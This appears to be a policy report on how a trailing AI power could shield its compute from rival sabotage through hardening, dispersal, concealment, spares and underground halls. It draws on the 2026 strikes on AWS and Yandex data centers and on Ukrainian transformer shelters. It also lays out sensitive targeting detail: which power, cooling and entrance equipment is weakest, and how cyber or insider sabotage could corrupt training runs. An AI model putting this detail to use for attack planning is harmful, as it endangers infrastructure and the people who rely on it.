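# Protecting AI Compute from Sabotage: Hardening, Dispersal and Concealment by a Trailing Power

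## What a trailing AI power has to protect, and against what

AI compute is the specialised chips, servers and networks that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. American firms own most of it, and a growing share sits in single data centers that each draw as much electricity as a city. China is a distant second. A trailing power in this position may fear that the leading power will disable its data centers before it can catch up.

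Sabotage here means any hostile act meant to slow a rival's AI program, from a computer virus to a missile strike. To limit the harm, a trailing power can harden its sites, for instance by building them underground. It can also disperse its chips over many places, conceal where they are, build decoys to draw weapons or attention away from the real targets, and keep backups so that it can start again. All of these measures cost money, and most slow down the research they protect, so a state has to judge how much safety each one adds.

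### The parts of a frontier program

A frontier AI program builds models near the limit of what anyone can build. Its most visible part is its chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series, which do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. The chips sit in buildings that need heavy cooling equipment and, in the largest cases, about a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures data centers from satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data center if they are less than about 10 km apart and share an owner or operator. A "site" in its counts can therefore be a whole campus with several separate targets.

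Apart from its compute, the program takes up almost no space. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit on a few ordinary disks, and whoever has them can run the model. The staff know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one problem, and they never write down much of what they know. A state can copy weights and code to a vault in an afternoon and guard its researchers, but it cannot copy chips, so protecting the program is mostly a matter of protecting compute.

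The damage an attack does also depends on what the chips are doing. Training produces a model's weights, which start as random numbers. At each step, the chips run data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and calculate a small correction to every weight. Thousands of chips share the work, each processing its own slice of the data, and they must combine their corrections before the next step can begin. A large run repeats this for weeks or months. Because each step needs results from every chip, engineers place the chips close together on very fast links, and one failed part can stall the whole run. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which they can resume it.

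Running a model is less vulnerable to the loss of chips than training one. The weights no longer change, and each request goes to a small group of chips that holds its own copy of the model and works independently of the other groups. If an attack disables a tenth of these chips, output falls by about a tenth, whereas losing a tenth of the chips during a training run stops the run until engineers reassign the work and restart from the last checkpoint.

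Chips differ in strength, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The unit is crude because it ignores how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology, gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export controls. The H20 does little arithmetic but has very fast memory access, and is arguably better than the H100 at running models. China bought roughly 1.5 million of them, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Figures in this unit probably understate what China can do when it runs models rather than trains them.

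### How concentrated compute is

In November 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centers with 15.1 GW of power for their computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The five sites with the most compute are all in the United States. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It puts the largest Chinese site in its table, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. The Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia reached 81,000 in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, or about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2 in Memphis.

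| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | – | 637,000 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | – | 130,000 |
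| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

The national shares are less certain than the figures for single sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, which draws on customs records and data on domestic production, reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including domestically made chips. An older count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States about 75% and China 15%. The difference between the two Chinese figures is not evidence of a decline, because the older count covers a sample of 500 known supercomputers and the newer one follows chips across borders. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the Chinese numbers in the supercomputer data as lower bounds, since they include only systems that researchers could verify.

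ChinaTalk's article estimates the total number of chips that China has obtained by any route. Its central estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of the world total at the time. The five American sites in the table now hold about 4.4 million together. Roughly 0.9 million of China's total came from Chinese chipmakers, 0.46 million from legal imports and 0.45 million from smuggling. The remaining million or so is outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies use it over the network. Without that part, China's share falls to about 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure.

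The compute a trailing power has to protect is the compute at home. Beijing cannot bury or hide a data center in Malaysia, and the leading power could cut off access to it with a new rule for cloud providers, without sabotage.

Much of the remaining uncertainty about China's total AI compute comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that is ever detected is unknown. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. An outside analyst can therefore measure a large campus quite closely by satellite and still be unsure of the national total by a factor of two or three.

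On these figures, China's compute is already fairly spread out. Horinger holds less than 5% of the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, and Zhangbei about 7%. It may look more spread out than it is, because larger Chinese sites may be missing from Epoch AI's map, which covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to its *AI data centers* page.

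### Forms of sabotage

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an idea modelled on nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper gives rivals two reasons to act: a state that lost control of a very capable AI would endanger everyone, and a state that kept control of one would threaten the survival of the others. Both reasons apply as much to a trailing power that is about to catch up as to the leader. Critics dispute whether such threats would keep the peace, but the paper's list of possible attacks is useful either way.

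Cyberattacks are at the bottom of the scale, and the attacker can deny them. An intruder in a site's network can switch off cooling, delete checkpoints, or quietly corrupt a training run so that the model comes out worse and engineers lose weeks looking for the fault. An insider can do the same things with a legitimate password, and can also damage equipment by hand or carry information out past any network defence. Attackers can also tamper with chips, firmware, pumps or transformers before they reach the site. Smuggled chips are especially vulnerable because the buyer has no clean chain of delivery and can't ask the manufacturer to inspect them.

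Open physical attacks are the next step up. An attacker can stop a site without touching the building by damaging its power supply, since lines and substations often stand outside the fence, but this may also black out the surrounding towns. The final step is to strike the data center itself with drones, missiles or bombs. A partial precedent is the Iranian drone that, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), struck an Amazon data center during the war in the Gulf.

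Attacks higher on the scale are more violent and make it easier for the victim to identify the attacker, but they do not always do more damage. An attacker who exploited a flaw in software that every site uses could disable more compute in a night than a salvo of missiles. Each level also requires different defences. Burying a data centre under fifty metres of rock, for example, would not stop a bribed engineer from sabotaging it.

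### Counting what survives

A simple formula helps to keep the protective measures apart. Take a single attack on all of a state's sites. For each site, let *c* be its compute, *f* the chance that the attacker finds it, *h* the chance that the attacker hits it once it is found, and *d* the chance that a hit destroys it. The compute that the state can expect to have left, its surviving compute S, is then:

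S = sum over all sites of c × (1 − f × h × d)

The attacker has to succeed at all three steps, so f × h × d is the chance of losing the site.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state keeps 1 million H100-equivalents at one site. Everyone knows where it is (f = 1), and the attacker is likely to hit it (h = 0.9) and to destroy what it hits (d = 0.9). The chance of loss is 0.81, so the state keeps 19% of its compute on average. If it instead spreads the same chips over ten equal sites, each about the size of Horinger or Zhangbei, hides them moderately well and gives them some protection, the values might be f = 0.7, h = 0.6 and d = 0.6. The chance of losing any one site is then 0.252, and the state keeps about 75% of its compute on average.

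The average improved because f, h and d fell, not because of the split itself. Ten sites that were as easy to find, hit and destroy as the single one would also keep 19% of the chips on average. Dispersal may well account for some of the fall, since an attacker with a limited number of aircraft or missiles can aim fewer of them at each of ten targets, but the rest has to come from concealment and hardening. Even if f, h and d stay the same, splitting changes the spread of outcomes, as long as the sites do not fail together. The chance of ending up with nothing is 81% with one exposed site and about 12% with ten equally exposed sites.

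In practice, sites often fail together, which makes the formula a poor guide. If the ten better-protected sites fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a million. If they all survive or fail together, that chance is one in four. The average survival rate is 75% in both cases, so a planner who looked only at S would miss the difference.

A shared secret can also lower the average. Suppose each of ten sites has only a 10% chance of being found on its own, with h and d still at 0.6. S is then 96%. Now suppose one contractor worked on all ten and left a list of the others at every site, so that whoever finds one finds them all. The chance that at least one site is found is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and S drops to 77%. Each extra site then makes it more likely that the whole network will be found. A defector, a supplier's order book, a common flaw in the chips' firmware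 or a shared stretch of the electricity grid can link sites in the same way.

S also counts chips without accounting for how well they can work together. If seven of ten sites survive, they will run models at about 70% of the old rate, but they can continue a large training run only if the state knows how to train one model across distant sites. The formula also leaves out model weights and people. An attacker can steal or corrupt the weights, or kill the people, without damaging any chips.

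Even so, it shows which term each measure changes. Concealment lowers f. Decoys lower h because some weapons go to the wrong place, and they can also lower f if the attacker cannot tell which sites are real. Air defences would also lower h. If the attack comes through a network, so does an air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside. Hardening lowers d. Dispersal divides the total into smaller amounts of c.

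The measures can also work against each other. Digging a deep hall lowers d, but the excavated rock is visible from above, which raises f. Because the three chances multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected loss, so a state does best to start with whichever is cheapest to halve. At Horinger, that is unlikely to be f, because Epoch AI has already mapped the site building by building.

The last factor, recovery, is not in the formula. S describes the day after the attack, but a state's compute a year later also depends on what it can repair, requisition, buy or build. Requisition may be the quickest of these. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top AI companies, and a government could give such chips to its leading project.

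A state can buy replacements for lost chips only if it has access to the market. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, so after a year or two a state that can still place orders may have received more computing power than it lost. But supply is tight even for favoured buyers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says chip production is the limiting factor in this year's buildout and new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026).

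A trailing power under export controls is worse placed to replace lost chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei mainly lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. China could probably rebuild data halls sooner than it could replace the chips in them. The first building at Horinger was running 20 months after land clearing began, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects in the United States typically take 24 months from approval to running chips.

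It therefore matters whether an attack destroys the chips or only stops them. A missile that hits the server hall forces the state to buy new chips. If the attacker wrecks the substation instead, the chips survive, and the length of the stoppage depends on how soon the state can restore power.

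## Power supply, transformers and cooling

The best-documented air attack on data centers took place on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone that came down nearby damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes that had begun in February. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, Iran very probably meant to hit the UAE sites, since it had been striking other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and a data center is hard to miss.

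These sites ran software for banks, payment firms and delivery apps rather than frontier AI training, but an AI campus uses the same kinds of electrical and cooling equipment, and more of it.

### What broke in the Gulf, and for how long

AWS first reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centers and started a fire. Firefighters then shut off both the site's power supply and its generators (CRN, *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*). Backup generators protect a site against grid failure, but they can't keep it running when firefighters need all power to the building cut. In a fuller account, AWS listed structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from putting out the fires (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*).

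Chan described the disruption as localized and limited, and by 3 March AWS was reporting progress in the UAE. On 30 April, however, the company said that recovery there would take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September it gave up on recovering any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular zone of the UAE, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports. AWS is still replacing equipment in the UAE, and for Bahrain it has promised only a further update in early 2027.

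Each estimate was worse than the one before, and after more than six months two of the damaged locations had not come back. AWS's updates do not show how much of the delay comes from wrecked servers, from power and cooling, and from the danger of further attacks. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months after the drones did, and that Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed".

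### Why the backup zones did not help enough

AWS divides each of its data center regions into at least three availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centers, physically separated from the other zones so that a fire or power cut in one should not spread to another. If a zone fails, the others take over its workloads.

This works well against accidents. Suppose each zone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being put out of action by an accident in any given month, and that accidents in different zones are independent. The chance that at least two of three zones go down in the same month is then about 3 in a million. An attacker, however, can choose to hit two zones at once. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack in a given month, a double loss becomes more than 300 times as likely as the calculation for accidents suggests.

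*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the strikes disabled two of the three AWS zones in the UAE at the same time and that the usual recovery plans failed. Three of the country's largest banks and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages. AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 km of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. They are far enough apart to escape a shared fire, but all three were within range of the same drones.

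AWS's Bahrain region lost one zone in March and kept running on the others while AWS urged customers to leave. A second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, but by then most customers had gone, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Redundancy gave customers several weeks to move, although it did not keep the region online.

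Distant backup capacity would have helped more. On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web host. Only about one in twenty customers was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker's Scientific American article, which Interfax-Ukraine carried in Ukrainian as *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* A trailing AI power could hardly copy this. It would not want to keep its best model's weights in a foreign data center, and would find few foreign hosts with thousands of idle AI chips. Its position is closer to that of the Gulf customers whose national laws forbade them to move data abroad and who, Christian notes, had to wait out the whole outage.

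### What operators and governments changed

The largest change is in the UAE, which had planned a 5 GW campus on a single 26-square-kilometre tract in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, the government will now probably spread most of it over several locations. Officials are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and some underground halls. The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, is to go ahead on its original site with some added protection against air attack. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

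The site of that first phase is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. In April Iran's armed forces published a map that they said showed the construction site. Building the campus farther from the base would have removed one reason for missiles to fly toward it, but the location is fixed once builders have poured foundations and connected a gigawatt of power.

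Russia has put pressure on operators to protect their sites. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* that a decree Vladimir Putin signed in late August 2026 lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its owners fail to protect it, including from drones. The chief executive of one Russian hosting company said that some data centers had already begun to reinforce their outdoor engineering equipment. Less than two months after the decree, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company.

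These reactions focus on drones and missiles because older security measures did not cover them. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that a data center's fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop a person on the ground.

### From the grid to the chip

A campus that draws a gigawatt takes its power from transmission lines at hundreds of thousands of volts, while its chips run on about one volt. The power passes through a chain of equipment in between, and the equipment closer to the chips is usually smaller, more numerous and easier to replace.

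The power lines end at a substation, usually a fenced, open-air yard. A campus can depend less on any one line by connecting to two, preferably from different parts of the grid. Utilities repair lines after every big storm and keep poles, cable and crews ready, so a broken line is rarely out for long.

The substation's large power transformers are a much greater problem. They step grid voltage down to the tens of thousands of volts that a campus distributes among its buildings. One can weigh several hundred tons, and manufacturers build each to the buyer's specified voltage, size and connections, so a utility can't simply borrow one from a neighbour. Demand has exceeded factory capacity for several years. Engineers usually install one more transformer than the load needs, which covers the failure of a single unit but not an attack on the whole substation.

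The power then passes through the switchgear, the breakers and switches that route it and cut off a faulty section before the fault spreads. Some of the switchgear is in the substation and some is in metal cabinets inside the buildings. Designers often build two parallel paths through it, so that either can feed a hall while technicians repair the other.

When the grid fails, batteries inside the building take over within milliseconds and last for minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators usually stand outdoors in long rows of containers, and they can run for as long as fuel is delivered. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a gigawatt campus running on generators alone would use about 6.5 million litres a day, or more than 200 road tankers. Diesel can therefore cover an outage of a day or two, but not one of several months.

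After the switchgear, smaller transformers and power supplies lower the voltage further for each rack. They are mass-produced, and operators keep spares.

The table gives order-of-magnitude estimates of how long American and European buyers have waited for new equipment in recent years. Quoted times for individual orders may differ.

| Equipment | Where it usually stands | How a site duplicates it | Wait for a new one |
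|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | Open yard | Extra unit in place, spare in storage | Two years or more |
| High-voltage switchgear | Open yard or light building | Two parallel paths | A year or more |
| Large gas turbine | Light building or open air | Extra units | Several years |
| Diesel generator | Containers outdoors | Extra units | Often over a year |
| Batteries | Indoors | Extra strings | Months |
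| Chillers and outdoor coolers | Roof or yard | Extra units, linked loops | Months |

China would probably wait less time than this for some of the equipment. It makes more transformers than any other country, and the state could direct factories to put a data center at the head of the queue. It is weaker at making the largest gas turbines, which come mainly from American, German and Japanese manufacturers. The leading power might therefore wait longer than China to recover from an attack on its substations, but China would wait far longer to recover from an attack on its chips.

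### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In older halls, fans blow cold air through the servers. The newest AI racks produce too much heat for that, so engineers bolt metal plates to the chips and pump liquid through them. The liquid passes its heat to a larger water loop, which carries it out of the building to chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers (banks of fans that blow outside air over the pipes).

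This last stage of cooling has to be outdoors because it releases heat into the air. Heat from underground sites must still reach the surface or a large body of water. Kahn lists cooling units among the exposed equipment whose failure can stop a data center even when the server halls are undamaged. Mint's *Decoded* makes the same point about power distribution.

A cooling failure can leave operators only minutes to react. Suppose a rack gives off 130 kW of heat and its share of the water in the loop weighs 200 kg. If the outdoor coolers stop but the pumps keep running, the water warms by 1 °C every six or seven seconds, and by 30 °C in a little over three minutes. Automatic controls slow the chips or shut them down well before the heat ruins them. A tank of cold water in the loop gives a site more time, provided that batteries power the pumps as well as the servers.

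Coolers are easier to duplicate than transformers. A campus has hundreds of them, so losing a few reduces its capacity by only a few per cent. A hall that relies on its own coolers stops if it loses them, but if engineers link the halls' cooling loops, the remaining coolers can share the load and every hall can keep running at somewhat lower power.

Air-cooled halls are also vulnerable to smoke. Yandex's data centers use free cooling, in which fans draw outside air through filters and straight past the servers. This saves a great deal of electricity in a cold country. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that, after the strikes of October 2026, computing specialists warned that nearby fires could have filled that air with soot. Carbon conducts electricity, so particles that settle on a circuit board can short it out, and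 combustion products also corrode the metal. Smoke could ruin a server in this way without any flame reaching it. The same specialists expected liquid cooling to hold up better in a fire, but Yandex had begun to introduce it only that summer.

### Outages and lost chips

For a trailing power, the closest real case of an attack on AI compute is the one on Yandex, because Russia, like China, cannot freely buy American chips and the company's three supercomputers existed largely to train AI models.

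Drones struck Yandex's site at Sasovo, which housed two of its data centers, on the night of 7 October, a second site at Kaluga the following night, and a third at Vladimir on the night of 10 October. Yandex's cloud service reported power-supply problems in one zone after the first attack, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. The Sasovo site is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry, and it is unclear whether the drones were aimed at the data centers or the plant.

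The day after that attack, Yandex said it could not yet tell whether the equipment at Sasovo could go back into service, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). The specialists in Meduza's article thought that all three machines had probably suffered serious damage, and that cleaning them could take months and replacing broken Nvidia chips could take years. On 26 October, Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

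Neither account settles the matter, because Yandex has an obvious interest in reassuring customers and investors, and the specialists were working from general knowledge of the cooling system. But even on the company's version, the machines were still switched off eighteen days after the first strike. The company also had to find other buildings with enough spare power and cooling to take them. That was possible for three machines of modest size. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* places the strongest only 101st on the current list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Moving the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger would be much harder, unless the state had built and powered empty halls in advance.

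Losing a site's chips can reduce a state's computing far more than losing the site's power. Suppose a state has 1 million H100-equivalents spread evenly over ten sites, which give it 12 million H100-equivalent-months of computing in a normal year. If one site loses power for six months, the state loses 600,000 H100-equivalent-months, or 5% of the year's total. If an attack destroys the chips at that site and the state needs 30 months to replace them, it loses 3 million, which is five times as much and equal to a quarter of a normal year's computing.

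A long enough power outage can set a campus back as much as losing its chips. A campus that waits two and a half years for transformers loses as much work as one that waits that long for chips, and its idle chips fall behind newer models in the meantime. But a state under export controls can keep outages short much more easily than it can replace chips, because it can buy or build electrical equipment in advance.

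#### What happens to a training run

When the grid fails, batteries and then generators should take over without interrupting the training run. Some AI campuses have generators for only part of their load, because backing up a gigawatt is expensive and training can tolerate an interruption. If the power does go out, the chips lose everything in their working memory, and engineers have to resume from the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, they lose half an hour of computing on average. Restarting tens of thousands of servers, and finding and replacing those that failed in the sudden shutdown, usually takes far longer than redoing the lost computing. A checkpoint stored only on the site's own disks is also inaccessible until the site has power again.

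A partial cooling failure can slow an entire training run. If cooling weakens in one corner of a hall and 5% of the chips drop to half speed to avoid overheating, the whole run drops to about half speed because the chips work in step. If engineers notice in time and take the hot chips out, the run continues at about 95% speed. Monitoring, rather than physical protection, prevents most of the loss in this case.

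If only part of the power comes back, engineers can restart the training run on fewer chips. Training on half the chips takes roughly twice as long, provided the model still fits in their combined memory. A trailing power with a half-powered campus would also have to decide whether to use those chips for training or for running models it already has.

### How Ukraine shielded its substations

Ukraine has more experience than any other country in keeping large transformers working under air attack. Russia began its mass strikes on the Ukrainian grid in October 2022, and high-voltage substations were among the main targets. Ukraine's engineers responded with three levels of physical protection.

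At the lowest level, crews surround the equipment with sandbags, concrete blocks and gabions (wire cages full of stone). This is cheap and quick, and it stops fragments and much of the blast from a near miss, but it leaves the top open. At the second level, builders put reinforced concrete around and over the transformer so that it can survive a direct hit from an attack drone. The third level is a much thicker shell meant to withstand missiles. It is by far the most expensive and the slowest to build, and progress on it lagged well behind the other two.

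Ukrainian officials credit the first two levels with saving many transformers. Most of the evidence comes from these officials, who have good reason not to publish where a shelter failed, so outsiders cannot work out a reliable survival rate. The shelters' limits are clearer. Heavy missiles remained a danger to anything with less than third-level protection. A surviving transformer is also of little use if the switchgear and lines around it are destroyed, and these are too spread out to enclose completely. In the spring of 2024 Russia shifted much of its effort to power stations, which cannot be enclosed in concrete, and the shielded transformers then had less electricity to carry.

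That shift matters for a data center that depends on the public grid, because its owner can protect the campus substation perfectly and still lose power to an attack on a generating plant two hundred kilometres away.

Ukraine's transformer shelters also had to let air through, because a transformer in a closed box overheats. A data center's coolers need much more air than a transformer does. Stokel-Walker reports that Peter Judge, an analyst at the data center research firm Uptime Institute, suggests putting protective screens around vulnerable equipment such as generators and ventilation units, and using nets or screens to make a site harder to observe from the air. The protective screens would roughly match Ukraine's first level of protection. They would stop fragments and perhaps a small drone, but not a missile.

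### Spares, shielding and on-site power for a one-gigawatt campus

A rough estimate shows which of these measures are worth their price. The Straits Times puts the cost of Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster, at $30 billion. All the other prices in the estimate are round assumptions. If the campus lasts five years, each idle month wastes about $500 million, or $16 million a day.

Suppose that the campus has five large transformers and that any four can carry the full gigawatt.

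| Measure | Assumption | Cost | Share of $30 billion | Equal to idle days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spare transformers in storage | $10 million each | $20 million | 0.07% | 1 |
| Concrete shelters against drones | $10 million for each of five transformers | $50 million | 0.2% | 3 |
| Screens around outdoor cooling | $100 per kW | $100 million | 0.3% | 6 |
| A quarter more cooling capacity | $1,000 per kW | $250 million | 0.8% | 15 |
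| Diesel generators for the full load | $1,000 per kW | $1 billion | 3.3% | 61 |
| Own gas power plant, 1.25 GW | $2,000 per kW | $2.5 billion | 8.3% | 152 |

The spares cost little compared with the loss they could prevent. Suppose an attack destroys three of the five transformers. The remaining two can power half the campus, and the rest stands idle until replacements arrive. If a new order takes 24 months and moving and connecting a spare takes two, the spares save the use of half the campus for 22 months, worth about $5.5 billion. They pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack over the campus's life exceeds about 1 in 275. Even if transformers cost five times the assumed price, the threshold is still below 2%.

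The spares have to be stored away from the substation, or the same strike may destroy them too. They also have to fit the equipment at each site. A state that gives all its campuses the same voltages and connections can keep one pool of spares for all of them, another small advantage of being able to dictate standards. The pool has to be large enough for an attack on several sites at once, because sizing it for ordinary breakdowns would repeat AWS's mistake with its zones.

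Shelters are worth adding to spares because an adversary who sees a new transformer arrive can strike again, as Russia did at Ukrainian substations. Shelters cost two and a half times as much as the spares, but the four cheapest measures in the table together cost only $420 million, or 1.4% of the price of the campus.

The case for an on-site power plant is much less clear. If the campus already has spare transformers, the plant can save at most the two months it takes to install them. Those two months are worth about $500 million for half the campus, and the plant costs $2.5 billion. The plant would save $3 billion if the public grid failed for six months, so it would pay for itself only if the chance of such a blackout were above 80%. A trailing power that expects a war like Ukraine's might still build one, but few others would.

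Two considerations soften this verdict. First, a gas plant is also useful in peacetime, because the campus buys less power from the grid and the developer can start work sooner without waiting for a grid connection. By the same arithmetic, opening five months earlier would cover the plant's entire cost. Second, a government in a race may value a month of lost research at much more than $500 million. That raises the value of every measure in the table by the same factor, so it can make the plant worthwhile but leaves the spares and shelters ahead of it.

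In the survival formula, replacing the grid connection with on-site power swaps one set of outdoor equipment for another. The turbines are as exposed as the substation was, they depend on a gas pipeline that runs a long way outside the fence, and the largest ones take years to replace. It is probably best to keep both the grid connection and the on-site plant, each able to carry at least half the load, because an attacker would then have to disable two systems that share little equipment.

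Cooling remains the hardest part to shield, because walls that stop a missile also block airflow. The extra quarter of cooling capacity in the table is therefore probably a better use of money than thicker screens. If its cooling loops are linked, a campus with a quarter more coolers than it needs could lose a fifth of them and still run every chip at full speed.

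## Building data centers underground

Shelters and screens protect the equipment around a data center. A state that fears heavy missiles can also put the server halls inside rock. This can protect the chips very well, which matters most to a state that can't replace them. The site still has to bring in electricity and staff and release its heat through a small number of openings.

### How rock and concrete protect

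A weapon that explodes on the surface sends most of its energy into the air. The rest travels down as a shock wave, which weakens as it spreads and as the rock absorbs it. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the charge, so wrecking a hall twice as deep takes about eight times as much explosive. A weapon that burrows before it explodes puts much more energy into the ground, and only the rock below the point where it stops protects the hall. A few metres of cover are enough against drones. Protection against the heaviest penetrating bombs, like those the United States dropped on Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in 2025, takes many tens of metres.

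Hard rock with few cracks, such as granite, stops a weapon sooner than soft rock and can span a wide hall with little support. But it also carries shock waves with little loss, and a wave that reflects off a tunnel's surface can tear slabs from the roof. Builders reinforce the rock with long steel bolts and sprayed concrete, and they can mount the servers on springs to soften the jolt.

Where there is no suitable hill, builders can dig a pit, build a reinforced concrete box in it and cover the box with earth. This is simpler than tunnelling, but each extra metre of depth requires a wider pit and a stronger roof. Semafor describes a bunker design by Survival Condo, a Kansas company, with concrete walls nine feet thick 200 feet below the surface. The company models it on Cold War missile silos, but an attack would still damage the bunker.

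In the open, a blast wave spreads in all directions and fades quickly, but in a tunnel it can only move along the passage, so it stays dangerous over a longer distance. Engineers therefore put bends and heavy doors between the entrance and the halls. They also leave thick walls of rock between halls so that a fire or collapse in one doesn't spread to the next.

An underground data center is most vulnerable at its openings. An attacker who can't reach the halls can collapse the entrance tunnel, cut the cables or wreck the pipes that carry heat out. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the Russian hosting company RUVDS, told Kommersant in *ЦОДы ищут бункер* that the lines into an underground structure usually share one shaft, which makes the shaft a single point of failure. Several entrances far apart reduce this risk, but each needs guarding and makes the site easier to spot by satellite.

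Burial therefore does much more to keep chips intact than to keep them running. After a successful strike on the entrances, the state faces an outage of weeks or months rather than the loss of its chips.

### Underground data centers in use

The largest well-documented example is Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former mine beside a Norwegian fjord. According to DatacenterDynamics, it has 120,000 square metres of floor in 75 halls and could grow to 200 MW. Datacenter Forum reports that a new connection to the regional grid raised its available power from 20 to 80 MW. Most sites leave their transformers in an open yard, but Lefdal put the ones for this expansion in separate halls deep inside the mountain, mainly to keep people and drones away.

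Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* describes the 80 MW level as 14 "streets" that branch off one 300-metre "avenue". This layout makes it easy to bring in equipment, but smoke or a blast wave in the avenue could reach every street that lacks a strong door.

Tencent has a partly buried site in Guizhou, a mountainous province in southwest China. It has room for 300,000 servers, a sixth of them in tunnels, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). If an ordinary server draws 300 to 500 watts, those in the tunnels draw about 15 to 25 MW in total. The South China Morning Post reports that the hill is 100 metres high and that all five entrances, each about 15 metres high, are on the same side. The hill gives the servers plenty of cover, but a single salvo could hit all the entrances because they are on the same side.

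Pionen, in Stockholm, is better known and much smaller. Kommersant reports that it is 30 metres underground in a former nuclear shelter and has a capacity of just over 1 MW.

| Site | Where the halls are | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Sweden | Underground | Just over 1 MW |
| Tencent, Guizhou | One-sixth of servers underground | Perhaps 15–25 MW in the tunnels |
| Lefdal, Norway | Underground | 80 MW, up to 200 MW planned |
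| Horinger, China | Surface | 170 MW |
| Colossus 2, United States | Surface | 946 MW |

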